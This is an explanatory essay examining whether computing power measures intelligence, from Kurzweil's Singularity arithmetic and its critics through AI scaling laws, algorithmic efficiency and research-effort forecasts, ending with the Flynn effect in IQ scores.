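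*V = c₁W* and *dW/dt = c₂V*

Knowledge then grows in proportion to how much there already is, like money at compound interest. But people also spend more on computers every year. If spending at time *t* is *c₃e^(c₄t)*, and knowledge grows with spending times speed, the interest rate itself keeps rising:

*dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W*

Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. The weak point of the model is *W*, the world's knowledge. Nobody has a measure of it apart from the machines that people build with it, so nobody can check that half of the model separately.

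The price record is better evidence than the model. Kurzweil fitted this curve to it:

*calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)*

For the year 2000, the curve gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. From 2000 onwards, it counts the simpler calculations of artificial neural networks instead of ordinary processor instructions. Kurzweil takes these calculations to be at least 100 times cheaper, and he estimates that the change brings his dates forward by about six years.

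Critics have mostly attacked the claim that all technology behaves like this. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of picking technologies that fit. One commenter there gives the counterexample of the speed record for crewed aircraft, which dates from 1976, and another gives the clock speed of computer chips. But the chip example supports Kurzweil's choice of measure because, as a third commenter replies, newer chips with slower clocks outperformed older ones by about as much as Moore's law would suggest. Even if other technologies stalled, computing had been getting rapidly cheaper for a century.

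### How many calculations does a brain make?

For the brain, Kurzweil's 2001 estimate multiplies the number of parts by their speed. He takes 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections to others, and has every connection make 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil multiplies his estimate for one brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by ten billion, which is more than the number of people, to get 2 × 10²⁶ for all human brains. He gets his dates by finding where these two totals fall on the curve of computing prices.

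| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | About 2023 | About 2037 |
| All human brains | About 2049 | About 2059 |

The figure of 200 per second is a maximum, because a connection takes about five milliseconds to reset before it can fire again. The estimate therefore assumes that every connection in the brain always fires at this rate. It also assumes that each firing counts as exactly one calculation.

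Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil instead estimated how much computing it takes to reproduce what one part of the brain does, then scaled up to the whole brain. His best-known example comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who studied the layer of the retina that detects edges and movement. This layer weighs 0.02 grams and makes about ten million detections a second. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec concluded that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The whole brain weighs 75,000 times as much as this layer, so he estimated that reproducing its work would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

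Kurzweil adds two more cases. Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations a second, and the brain regions that do this hold at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons. A group at the University of Texas simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with 10⁸ calculations a second.

| Estimate | Basis for the whole brain | Calculations per second |
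|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by weight | 10¹⁴ |
| Watts | Locating sounds, scaled up by share of neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| University of Texas | Cerebellum, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil's working figure | The estimates above, with a margin | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil's upper figure | Every connection, with 1,000 calculations per firing | 10¹⁹ |

The upper figure is for copying a particular person's brain in detail, while the others are for doing what brains in general do. Kurzweil thinks the first three estimates are about right because they agree. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the regions were a representative sample of the brain. Researchers could copy the retina and the early stages of hearing because those regions do repetitive work that people understand fairly well. If the regions we use to plan a holiday or follow an argument do more computation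 per neuron, all three estimates are too low.

Later work hasn't settled how much computing power is needed to match the brain. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as it does, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. His central guess falls between Moravec's and Kurzweil's, but his upper figure is a million times that guess.

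### Where the billion comes from

In the early 2030s, according to the 2005 book, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The world will be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's new machines will then do 10²⁶ calculations a second, as many as all human brains together (Kurzweil now rounds the brain to 10¹⁶). By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ by itself:

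10²⁶ × (10¹² ÷ 10³) = 10³⁵ calculations per second from one year's machines

10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 10⁹ times all human brains

Kurzweil's figure of a billion is the number of thousand-dollar lots in a trillion dollars. It is a round number because he chose the moment when a thousand dollars' worth of computing would match the computing power of all human brains.

His choice of 2045 is a little early according to the appendix to the same book, where $1,000 doesn't buy 10²⁶ until around 2049. For 2045 his curve gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would make the new machines 24 million times as powerful as all human brains rather than a billion times. The book is also inconsistent about annual spending. The main text puts it at somewhat over $100 billion, reaching $1 trillion by 2030, while the appendix puts it at about $1 trillion already. Kurzweil was working to the nearest few powers of ten, so his "one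 billion" is only a rough estimate.

AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, rebuilt the argument step by step in its analysis *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found other gaps. For example, Kurzweil compares all living brains with the machines made in a single year, when he should compare them with all the machines in use. This makes little difference if machines wear out quickly. If they last four years and output doubles annually, the machines in use have slightly less than twice the capacity of those made in the latest year.

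A more serious gap is that the argument doesn't explain why the *Singularity*, Kurzweil's name for a time when technology changes too fast for people with ordinary brains to follow, should wait for a billionfold increase. He says that the early 2030s won't qualify because our intelligence won't yet have expanded profoundly. Yet by his own calculations, the machines built each year will by then add as much intelligence as all of humanity has. It is hard to see why that wouldn't be a profound expansion, unless machines can match the number of calculations human brains perform without matching their intelligence.

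Kurzweil switches from counting calculations to talking about intelligence in the middle of a sentence. He writes that $1,000 of computation will equal 10²⁶ calculations a second, "so the intelligence created per year" will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. The inference would work if every calculation contributed the same amount of intelligence, whichever machine did it and whatever the calculation was for, but he offers no argument for this.

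In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had treated the number of scientists, their intelligence and their speed separately. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, and says that a year would be like a millennium for them. He then makes them a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, and gets a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century and the extra intelligence adds nothing. Kurzweil clearly thinks that intelligence is more than speed and numbers, but he has no way to include it in the calculation.

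### Hardware, software and a few years either way

Kurzweil calls enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and he considers the software of intelligence even more important. Without that software, he says in Edge's *The Singularity*, "you just have an extremely fast calculator."

Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. Researchers would cut a frozen brain into thin slices and record every connection, and by about 2030 they would send robots the size of blood cells through a living brain's capillaries to scan it from inside. He thought models of brain regions could work without imitating every molecule, just as an artificial pancreas can regulate insulin without simulating each cell. He expected hardware equal to a brain to cost $1,000 by about 2020, with the software following about ten years later.

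The billionfold claim makes sense as a claim about how many minds computers could run. Suppose someone has written a program that does everything a human mind does and needs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The machines of 2045 could then run 10¹⁹ copies of it, a billion for each of ten billion people. This could be true even if none of the copies were more intelligent than an average person.

Kurzweil also thinks that errors in his estimates hardly matter, because computing power keeps doubling and even a huge shortfall takes relatively few doublings to make up. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than he supposed, the Singularity would come about eight years later. The delay would be about fifteen years if he were off by a factor of a million, and about twenty-one if he were off by a factor of a billion.

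This is a good defence of the date, but not of the claim that the machines of 2045 will be a billion times as powerful as humanity. That multiple falls to a million if a brain makes 10¹⁹ calculations a second, Kurzweil's upper figure, and rises to a hundred billion if Moravec is right. An error large enough to delay the Singularity by twenty-one years would leave the machines made in 2045 exactly as powerful as humanity. The defence of the date also requires the doublings to continue at least once a year. If each takes two years, a thousandfold error delays the Singularity by twenty years instead of eight.

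### Searle on what computers do

In April 1999, the philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's previous book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in The New York Review of Books. He accepted everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power but denied that this growth had anything to do with minds.

Searle distinguishes two senses of "intelligent". In the first, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks and can use them to solve problems. A pocket calculator has no intelligence in this sense because it has no mental processes. In the second sense, which Searle considers metaphorical but legitimate, the calculator is more intelligent at arithmetic than he is because it gives people better results. Searle accuses Kurzweil of shifting from the second sense to the first. He argues that a computer simulating a brain doesn't think, just as a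 computer simulating a stomach doesn't digest pizza.

The New York Review of Books printed Kurzweil's reply the following month. He said he was talking about "functionally equivalent" re-creations, not simulations, and that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza. Searle answered that his calculator is functionally equivalent to him in producing sums, but not in the conscious thinking he does to get them, so Kurzweil would have to say which function he meant.

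Searle's point about whether machines have minds stands until somebody shows that doing the right calculations is enough for having one. It doesn't apply to claims about how well machines perform, since Searle accepts that use of the word "intelligence".

He argues that computation, too, depends on the observer. Inside a calculator there are only changing voltages, and they count as adding 2 and 2 because people have decided what the voltages stand for. This matters for estimates of the brain's power. Kurzweil counts a neuron firing across a connection as one calculation in 2001 and as a thousand in his upper figure of 2005. Neither count is wrong, because they use different descriptions of the same event, and somebody has to choose a description before there is anything to count. There is still a definite answer to how many calculations an actual program needs to match people at an actual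 task, and Moravec's estimate is of this kind.

Searle also describes how the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while a good human player might consider a few hundred before moving. Kasparov still won one of the six games and drew three, a much closer result than the position counts would suggest. He made up for a disadvantage of at least a millionfold by doing something with his few hundred positions that counting them doesn't measure.

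### Allen on software

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the other half of Kurzweil's case in an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level machines need software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045, because science advances irregularly and each discovery about the brain reveals further complications, a problem they called the "complexity brake".

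They think even a perfect map of a brain wouldn't be enough. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they say that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. AI Impacts thought that neither man had supported his case well enough. Allen described progress as slow and the distance as great, but he gave no numbers for either, so we can't tell whether researchers will arrive by 2045. Kurzweil argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, citing sharper brain scans and growing databases. But doubling the data about the brain doesn't double our understanding of it, and he never worked out how many doublings the software would take.

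Later developments have counted against both views. The programs that now hold conversations and write software came from training large neural networks, mostly on text, and didn't require dissecting a brain. Allen and Greaves had seen little sign that building from scratch would work. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computers would learn to read and could then go through all the world's books and journals, but he thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan. Allen was still right that faster hardware doesn't improve a program by itself, since a chess program can't translate a letter even on a computer a million times faster.

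### The forecast for 2023

The first date in Kurzweil's 2001 forecast has now passed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600. It does roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. Kurzweil forecast 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000, about 400 times as much. According to his curve, $1,000 should have bought the card's performance by about 2016.

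Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which the card performs about eight times faster. Since Kurzweil's curve counts neural-network calculations after 2000, this is probably the fairer comparison. The card would still have to be more than 20 times faster to reach even the rounder 10¹⁶ that he used in 2005. His prediction for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected one to reach 10¹⁶ early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011, though it cost far more than $1,000.

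In 2023, $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing by Moravec's estimate of the brain's capacity, at least in lower-precision arithmetic, but not by Kurzweil's. A graphics card still did not provide a human-like mind by itself, which Kurzweil would readily attribute to software.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two main dates, 2029 for machines that match people and 2045 for the Singularity. But when the book came out, he told the *Guardian* that we would expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045, where he had once written of a billionfold increase. The newer figure seems to be about people who have connected their brains to computers, while the older one was about a year's output of machines. He gave no way of measuring intelligence for either figure, so we can't tell whether he has cut his forecast by a factor of a thousand or is forecasting something else.

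### What gets lost in the total

Even if the forecasts of computing power had all been exactly right, the world's total would still be a strange measure of intelligence, because it doesn't depend on what the machines are doing. An idle data centre counts as much as a busy one. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that at least 99 percent of the capacity of computers on the internet was going unused, and he saw an opportunity to put the idle machines to work. For the 2040s, though, he assumed that machine intelligence would always run at full capacity, while he described the 10²⁶ calculations of human brains as poorly used.

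A badly programmed machine's calculations also count in full. Suppose two computers have to put a million names in alphabetical order. One compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other uses a standard sorting method and needs about 20 million. Both produce the same list, and few people would call the first computer more intelligent for doing 25,000 times as much calculating.

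Kurzweil recognizes this problem and illustrates it with a rock. One could describe the atoms in a one-kilogram rock as carrying out 10⁴² calculations a second, but the rock is not intelligent, because almost none of that computation is useful. One can drop it and time the fall, which he rates at one calculation a second. He proposes to count only useful computation. If two methods give the same result, both should get credit only for the amount of computation that the simpler one needs. He also applies this rule to the brain, using it to justify choosing an estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second over 10¹⁹.

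The rule is sensible, but it invalidates Kurzweil's calculation. To apply it to the machines of 2045, we would have to know what they will be doing and the simplest way to do it, and we can't work out either from the price of chips. If a programmer found a way to do everything a brain does with 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the rule would also cut every human being's measured intelligence to a hundredth of what it was, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

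If the program stays the same, total computing power does measure how much work can be done. Twice as much computing can run twice as many copies of a translation program, which will translate twice as many letters. This doubling of output gives "twice" a clear meaning, and it may be what matters most to anyone who cares about the world's total mental capacity, but the translations will be no better than before.

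Measuring intelligence by total computing power also counts a billion slow machines as equal to one that is a billion times faster. They are equal for work that splits into independent parts, such as checking a billion photographs for faces. Other jobs include steps that must wait for earlier ones. If those steps make up one twentieth of a job, even unlimited help with the rest cannot get it done more than twenty times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. A billion slow minds might therefore survey every street in the world in a morning but take longer than one fast mind to follow a long proof.

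A faster mind is also not the same as a better one. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to the writer Ted Chiang, quotes his example of a program that is exactly as capable as an average human programmer. Chiang says that running it a hundred times faster for a year is equivalent to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but work on the assigned program. That person would get a lot done, but a brilliant programmer might solve in an afternoon some problems that an average one wouldn't solve in a hundred years. By Kurzweil's measure, the person in the room has still done far more thinking than the brilliant programmer.

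## Does computing power measure the intelligence of today's AI models?

Kurzweil had no formula relating the number of calculations a machine makes to how well it performs any task. Since 2020 researchers have had one for *language models*, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text and adjusting itself after each error. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported tests on models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. Their errors shrank along a smooth curve as compute increased. This gave people a much better reason than Kurzweil had to treat compute as a measure of what a machine can do.

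### What the formula predicts

Kaplan and colleagues scored each prediction by the probability that the model had given to the word that actually came next. The *loss* is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over a text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A word that the model gave an even chance adds 0.69, and a word that it gave one chance in a hundred adds 4.6. If developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more text, the formula is

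*loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05*

where *C* is the training compute and *C₀* is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developers split it into pieces. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. To halve the loss, developers would need 2²⁰ times as much, or about a million times.

The curve has to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict every word of a text they haven't read. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, very roughly, that the floor for their text might be near 1.7. A later textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds such a floor to the formula as a constant.

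Although loss is exactly defined, it is hard to say how much better a model has become when its loss falls. Suppose ten times the compute lowers the loss from 3 to 2.67. Some researchers prefer to undo the logarithm, which gives roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. That number falls 28 percent, from 20 to 14.5. If the loss cannot go below 1.7, its distance from that floor falls 25 percent. Kaplan and colleagues thought this distance might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small drop in it could mean a large improvement in quality.

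The formula also doesn't predict which tasks a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, just as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't reveal which inventions are behind it. Steady improvement on each step of a problem can produce an abrupt change in how often a model solves the whole problem. If a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed about 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 82 percent.

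On some tasks, larger models don't improve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on some got worse with scale, while on others it rose and fell or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that performance improves reliably on as few as 39 percent of tasks. It also cites a finding that loss corresponds to ability, even across models of different sizes and designs, as long as they learned from the same text. A model that learned from legal contracts and one that learned from computer code could have the same loss but be good at quite different things.

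### Barak's local unit

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed that compute is a "local unit" of intelligence, much as dollars are for wealth. Dollars leave out future earnings and social connections, and they are hard to compare across countries or decades, but within one place and time, people with more dollars are generally wealthier. Similarly, he argued, among models that share a general architecture and whose developers follow the best current methods, the one with more training compute is more intelligent. He refused to put humans, elephants and OpenAI's model GPT-4 on one scale, noting that humans seem to surpass elephants in most respects but that elephants have impressive memories.

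This is mostly a claim about order, so it avoids the trouble with "twice as intelligent". But Barak went further. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, developers teach it to follow instructions and be useful. At the time, pretraining took more than 99.9 percent of the compute, and Barak concluded that the pretrained model holds more than 99.9 percent of the intelligence. That follows only if every calculation contributes the same amount, as Kurzweil had assumed.

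The comparison with money also makes compute look like a slightly better measure than it is. People can still spend the money they have, but training compute has been used up by the time training ends. It is more like the money a family has spent on a child's schooling. Children with expensive educations may know more on average, but a better school can teach the same things for less.

### Altman's logarithm

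In February 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. By resources he chiefly meant training compute, data and the compute a model uses while answering. Altman thanked Barak for reviewing drafts, but the two treat compute differently. If compute is a unit of intelligence as a dollar is a unit of wealth, ten times as much compute should mean ten times the intelligence, whereas under Altman's formula each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount.

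Take four models that differ only in training compute:

| Training compute (operations) | Intelligence as a direct count | As a logarithm | As a logarithm, with compute in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 100 | 26 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 27 | 4 |

The second model's figure is ten times the first's in one column, about 4 percent higher in the next and double in the last. The last two columns differ only because they use different units of compute, and changing the unit adds a constant to every logarithm. Altman's formula therefore gives an interval scale at best, like Celsius, so anyone who accepts it can't say that one model is twice as intelligent as another. On this scale, Kurzweil's billionfold increase would be nine steps, each representing a tenfold increase.

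The choice of scale also determines whether progress looks explosive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, if intelligence were proportional to compute, it would rise 125-fold in three years and more than 15,000-fold in six. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase in compute, it would rise by about 0.7 of a step every year.

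Altman supports his formula with the scaling laws, which he says hold over many orders of magnitude. They give it some support, because a curve with such a small exponent looks much like a logarithm over a limited range. From a loss of 3, successive tenfold increases in compute reduce the loss by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, which are fairly equal steps. The resemblance fails over a longer range, because the loss approaches a floor and a logarithm has no limit. Using the scaling laws to support the formula also assumes that equal drops in loss are equal gains in intelligence.

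Evidence from tasks is more relevant. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, also uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as Altman would expect. But the spacing between the scores depends on the researchers' assumption that an S-shaped curve relates capability to test results. Stretching the whole scale or shifting it up or down would also fit the results equally well. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means.

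Neither Barak nor Altman got his scale by measuring intelligence and comparing it with compute. In his essay's third observation, Altman claims that when intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially. This would largely offset the diminishing returns implied by his logarithm. If each step took ten times the spending and multiplied the value by ten, value would grow in proportion to spending, and with faster growth it would eventually outpace spending. This may be a good argument for continuing to invest, but it is a claim about economics, and Altman gives no figures for it.

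### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which did better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. The gap between them on Ho and colleagues' combined score was about as large as a typical year's progress by the best models. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which had not happened with any earlier version of GPT.

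The explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They then found ways to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and extra post-training began to improve performance much more. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, developers could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The exact saving varies with the benchmark, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that 99.9 percent of the compute supplies 99.9 percent of the intelligence.

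Like GPT-5, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but it did not clearly beat its best competitors.

Barak could answer, consistently with his claim, that reasoning models come from a new training method, so comparing them with GPT-4.5 is like comparing dollars with yen. But then computing power stops being a usable unit whenever somebody finds a better method, and developers are always looking for one.

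Another defence is to count more of the compute. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have needed more compute altogether. Developers may also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Counting this extra compute might restore the expected order in this case. But it would also mean that two identical models could differ in intelligence because one company ran more failed experiments.

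### How fast methods improve

Better methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which means that a model needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. Estimates of the rate vary widely. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found that the compute needed for a given level fell about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues' 2025 work estimated about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, starts from the 2024 study and arrives at 16-fold and 60-fold. Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold, and a sixtyfold gain to 216,000-fold.

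The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI looked at 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and asked how little compute later developers needed to match a level that somebody had already reached. Matching a level is easier than reaching it first, because a new model can learn from an existing one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of its training compute. Developers have also greatly improved the text they train on, so part of what people call algorithmic progress is better data.

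The evidence is also thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho and colleagues had only three families of Meta's models, with four models in each, to estimate how capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. One family implied an annual gain of about fourfold and another about twentyfold. MIRI's figures of 16 and 60 come from the same data, the first as a median across capability levels and the second as a weighted average. Newer models may also score higher partly because they trained on similar questions or on leaked test questions, which would make methods seem to have improved faster than they did.

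More fundamentally, the gain in efficiency may depend on how much compute one has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better level. If developers train larger transformers every year but invent nothing, measured efficiency will therefore improve every year when the baseline is the LSTM, but not when it is the first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes whose benefit grows with compute account for most of the gains they could trace up to 2023, although they had to extrapolate from small experiments to far larger models.

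Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold. Even a twofold fall would be a serious problem for using compute to measure intelligence, because a model could match last year's with half the compute.

Researchers allow for this by multiplying a model's training compute by its gain in efficiency to get its *effective compute*. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to match an old one, each calculation counts as ten. This is useful for forecasting, but it loses the main advantage of compute, which is that researchers can count it without testing the model. To find effective compute, they must measure the model's performance and then estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match it. The result depends on which older method they choose.

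### Compute spent on answering

Each model has a single figure for training compute, but its performance can also depend on how much compute it uses to answer. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and wrong solutions are easy to spot, it will find a right answer within a hundred attempts more than 99 percent of the time, without any further training. Extra attempts don't help with a puzzle that the model has no chance of solving.

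Altman's formula includes this compute, which is better than counting training compute alone. But the two kinds of compute don't add up to a single amount of intelligence in any obvious way. When we give students more time on an exam, we don't conclude that the extra time made them more intelligent. A test of what a system can do has to state how long the system may work. To compare models, we also have to decide whether a quick model and a slow one that reach the same answer are equally intelligent. Legg and Hutter's remark that speed is essential to learning suggests that many people would say they are not.

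### Counting researchers instead of calculations

Some recent forecasts measure the work that machines do rather than the number of calculations they perform. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines *AI research effort* as the thinking useful for research that all active AI systems contribute at a given time. It measures this effort informally by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. This measure avoids two of the oddities in Kurzweil's totals because it excludes idle data centres and the extra calculations of inefficient programs.

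They estimate its growth by multiplying two factors. The compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of work of a given quality that each unit of compute can do grows about tenfold. This second figure rests partly on falling prices and partly on effective training compute, which they also put at more than tenfold a year (4.5-fold from more compute and threefold from better methods). Together the factors give

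2.5 × 10 = 25 times as much AI research effort each year

Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort grows at least 600 times faster, because it increases 25-fold a year, a gain of 2,400 percent. Measured by doubling time, AI effort grows about 80 times faster, since it doubles about every two and a half months and human effort doubles about every eighteen years.

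At first, even this growth would add little to total research effort. Suppose ten million human researchers work alongside AI systems equivalent to 100,000 more. After one year, the systems would be equivalent to 2.5 million researchers, and the total would have risen by 28 percent. In the second year, the total would grow almost sixfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think machines are fairly likely to match human research effort within a decade or two. In their conservative scenario, AI effort then grows ten-millionfold over the following decade, even though training runs have stopped getting larger. They calculate that a 600-fold rise in total effort would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into ten years.

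The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use every improvement to run more copies at the same level of ability. A tenfold rise in effective training compute therefore counts as ten times as many AI researchers, whereas Altman would count it as one step of intelligence. Both can be right, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are estimating an amount of work and Altman is describing the quality of a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their figure is probably too low, since developers could also make the AI researchers smarter, but they don't estimate by how much.

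Adding machine work to human work also assumes that one can replace the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their simple model makes this assumption, and that real research needs laboratories and experiments that take time. They reply that mathematics and computer science could still advance quickly, and that people would design far better experiments with so much thinking available. To allow for such obstacles, they raise the required increase in AI effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and their scenarios still easily exceed it.

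This reply works if the obstacles slow research by some fixed factor, but less well if people have to do part of every project themselves. By Amdahl's law, if humans had to do a tenth of each project, no number of machine researchers could make it go more than ten times faster. Whether a trillionfold rise in machine effort matters more than a thousandfold rise would depend on the tasks that machines still can't do, and the total doesn't measure those.

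Measuring AI in units of human research time can also mislead. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They say that in some ways this achieved what would have taken a researcher millions of years in the laboratory. By that conversion, AlphaFold was equivalent to a larger workforce than any science has ever had, even though it can't read a paper or choose a research question.

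MacAskill and Moorhouse move from the amount of work to intelligence when they describe the 100,000 AI researchers multiplying. They write that as the amount of effort keeps doubling, it would be "rapidly outsmarting" all working researchers and then all eight billion living humans. Enough copies of a competent researcher would do more research than humanity does. But whether they would also have ideas that no human could have depends on how good each copy is and how well they work together, and we can't infer either from the number of copies.

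## Did people become more intelligent when their IQ scores rose?

Intelligence tests compare how well people think. Scores rose so much during the twentieth century that someone with an average score at the end of the century would have ranked in the top few percent at the start. Psychologists call this rise the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. They still disagree about whether people became more intelligent.

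The rise doesn't show up in ordinary IQ scores, because test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. To see it, researchers give the same people an old test and its replacement. People nearly always score higher on the old one, because it compares them with an earlier generation. Some armies also gave the same test to young men for decades, so researchers can compare one year's recruits with another's. Psychologists had noticed rising scores by the 1930s but mostly blamed them on unrepresentative samples.

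### How much scores rose

In 1987 Flynn reported gains of 5 to 25 IQ points in one generation in fourteen countries. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people. Between 1909 and 2013, scores on full test batteries rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade, or about two standard deviations altogether.

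IQ scores rose unevenly. They rose by less than a point a decade at first, then by about 7 points a decade from the 1920s to the mid-1930s. The rate fell to about 2 points around the Second World War, was then 3 until the mid-1970s, and has since been about 2.3.

Scores rose most on tests of fluid intelligence, such as continuing a series of numbers, and least on tests of crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary. The last column of this table shows how an average person from the first year of each period would score by the standards of its final year, based on Pietschnig and Voracek's yearly rates multiplied by the length of the period.

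| Kind of test | Period | Points gained a year | Earlier average by later standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 1924–2013 | 0.41 | About 64 |
| Full battery | 1909–2013 | 0.28 | About 71 |
| Crystallised | 1912–2011 | 0.21 | About 79 |

Flynn found even larger differences within a single test for American children. Between 1947 and 2002, they gained about 24 points on a section called Similarities, which asks what two things have in common. They gained only about 3 points on average on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge.

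### The average person of 1900

Flynn pointed out that treating these gains as gains in intelligence leads to an absurd conclusion. At three points a decade, scores rise 30 points in a century. By the standards of 2000, the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ of 70, roughly the cutoff psychologists use for intellectual disability. Half the population would have fallen below that cutoff, compared with about 2 percent today.

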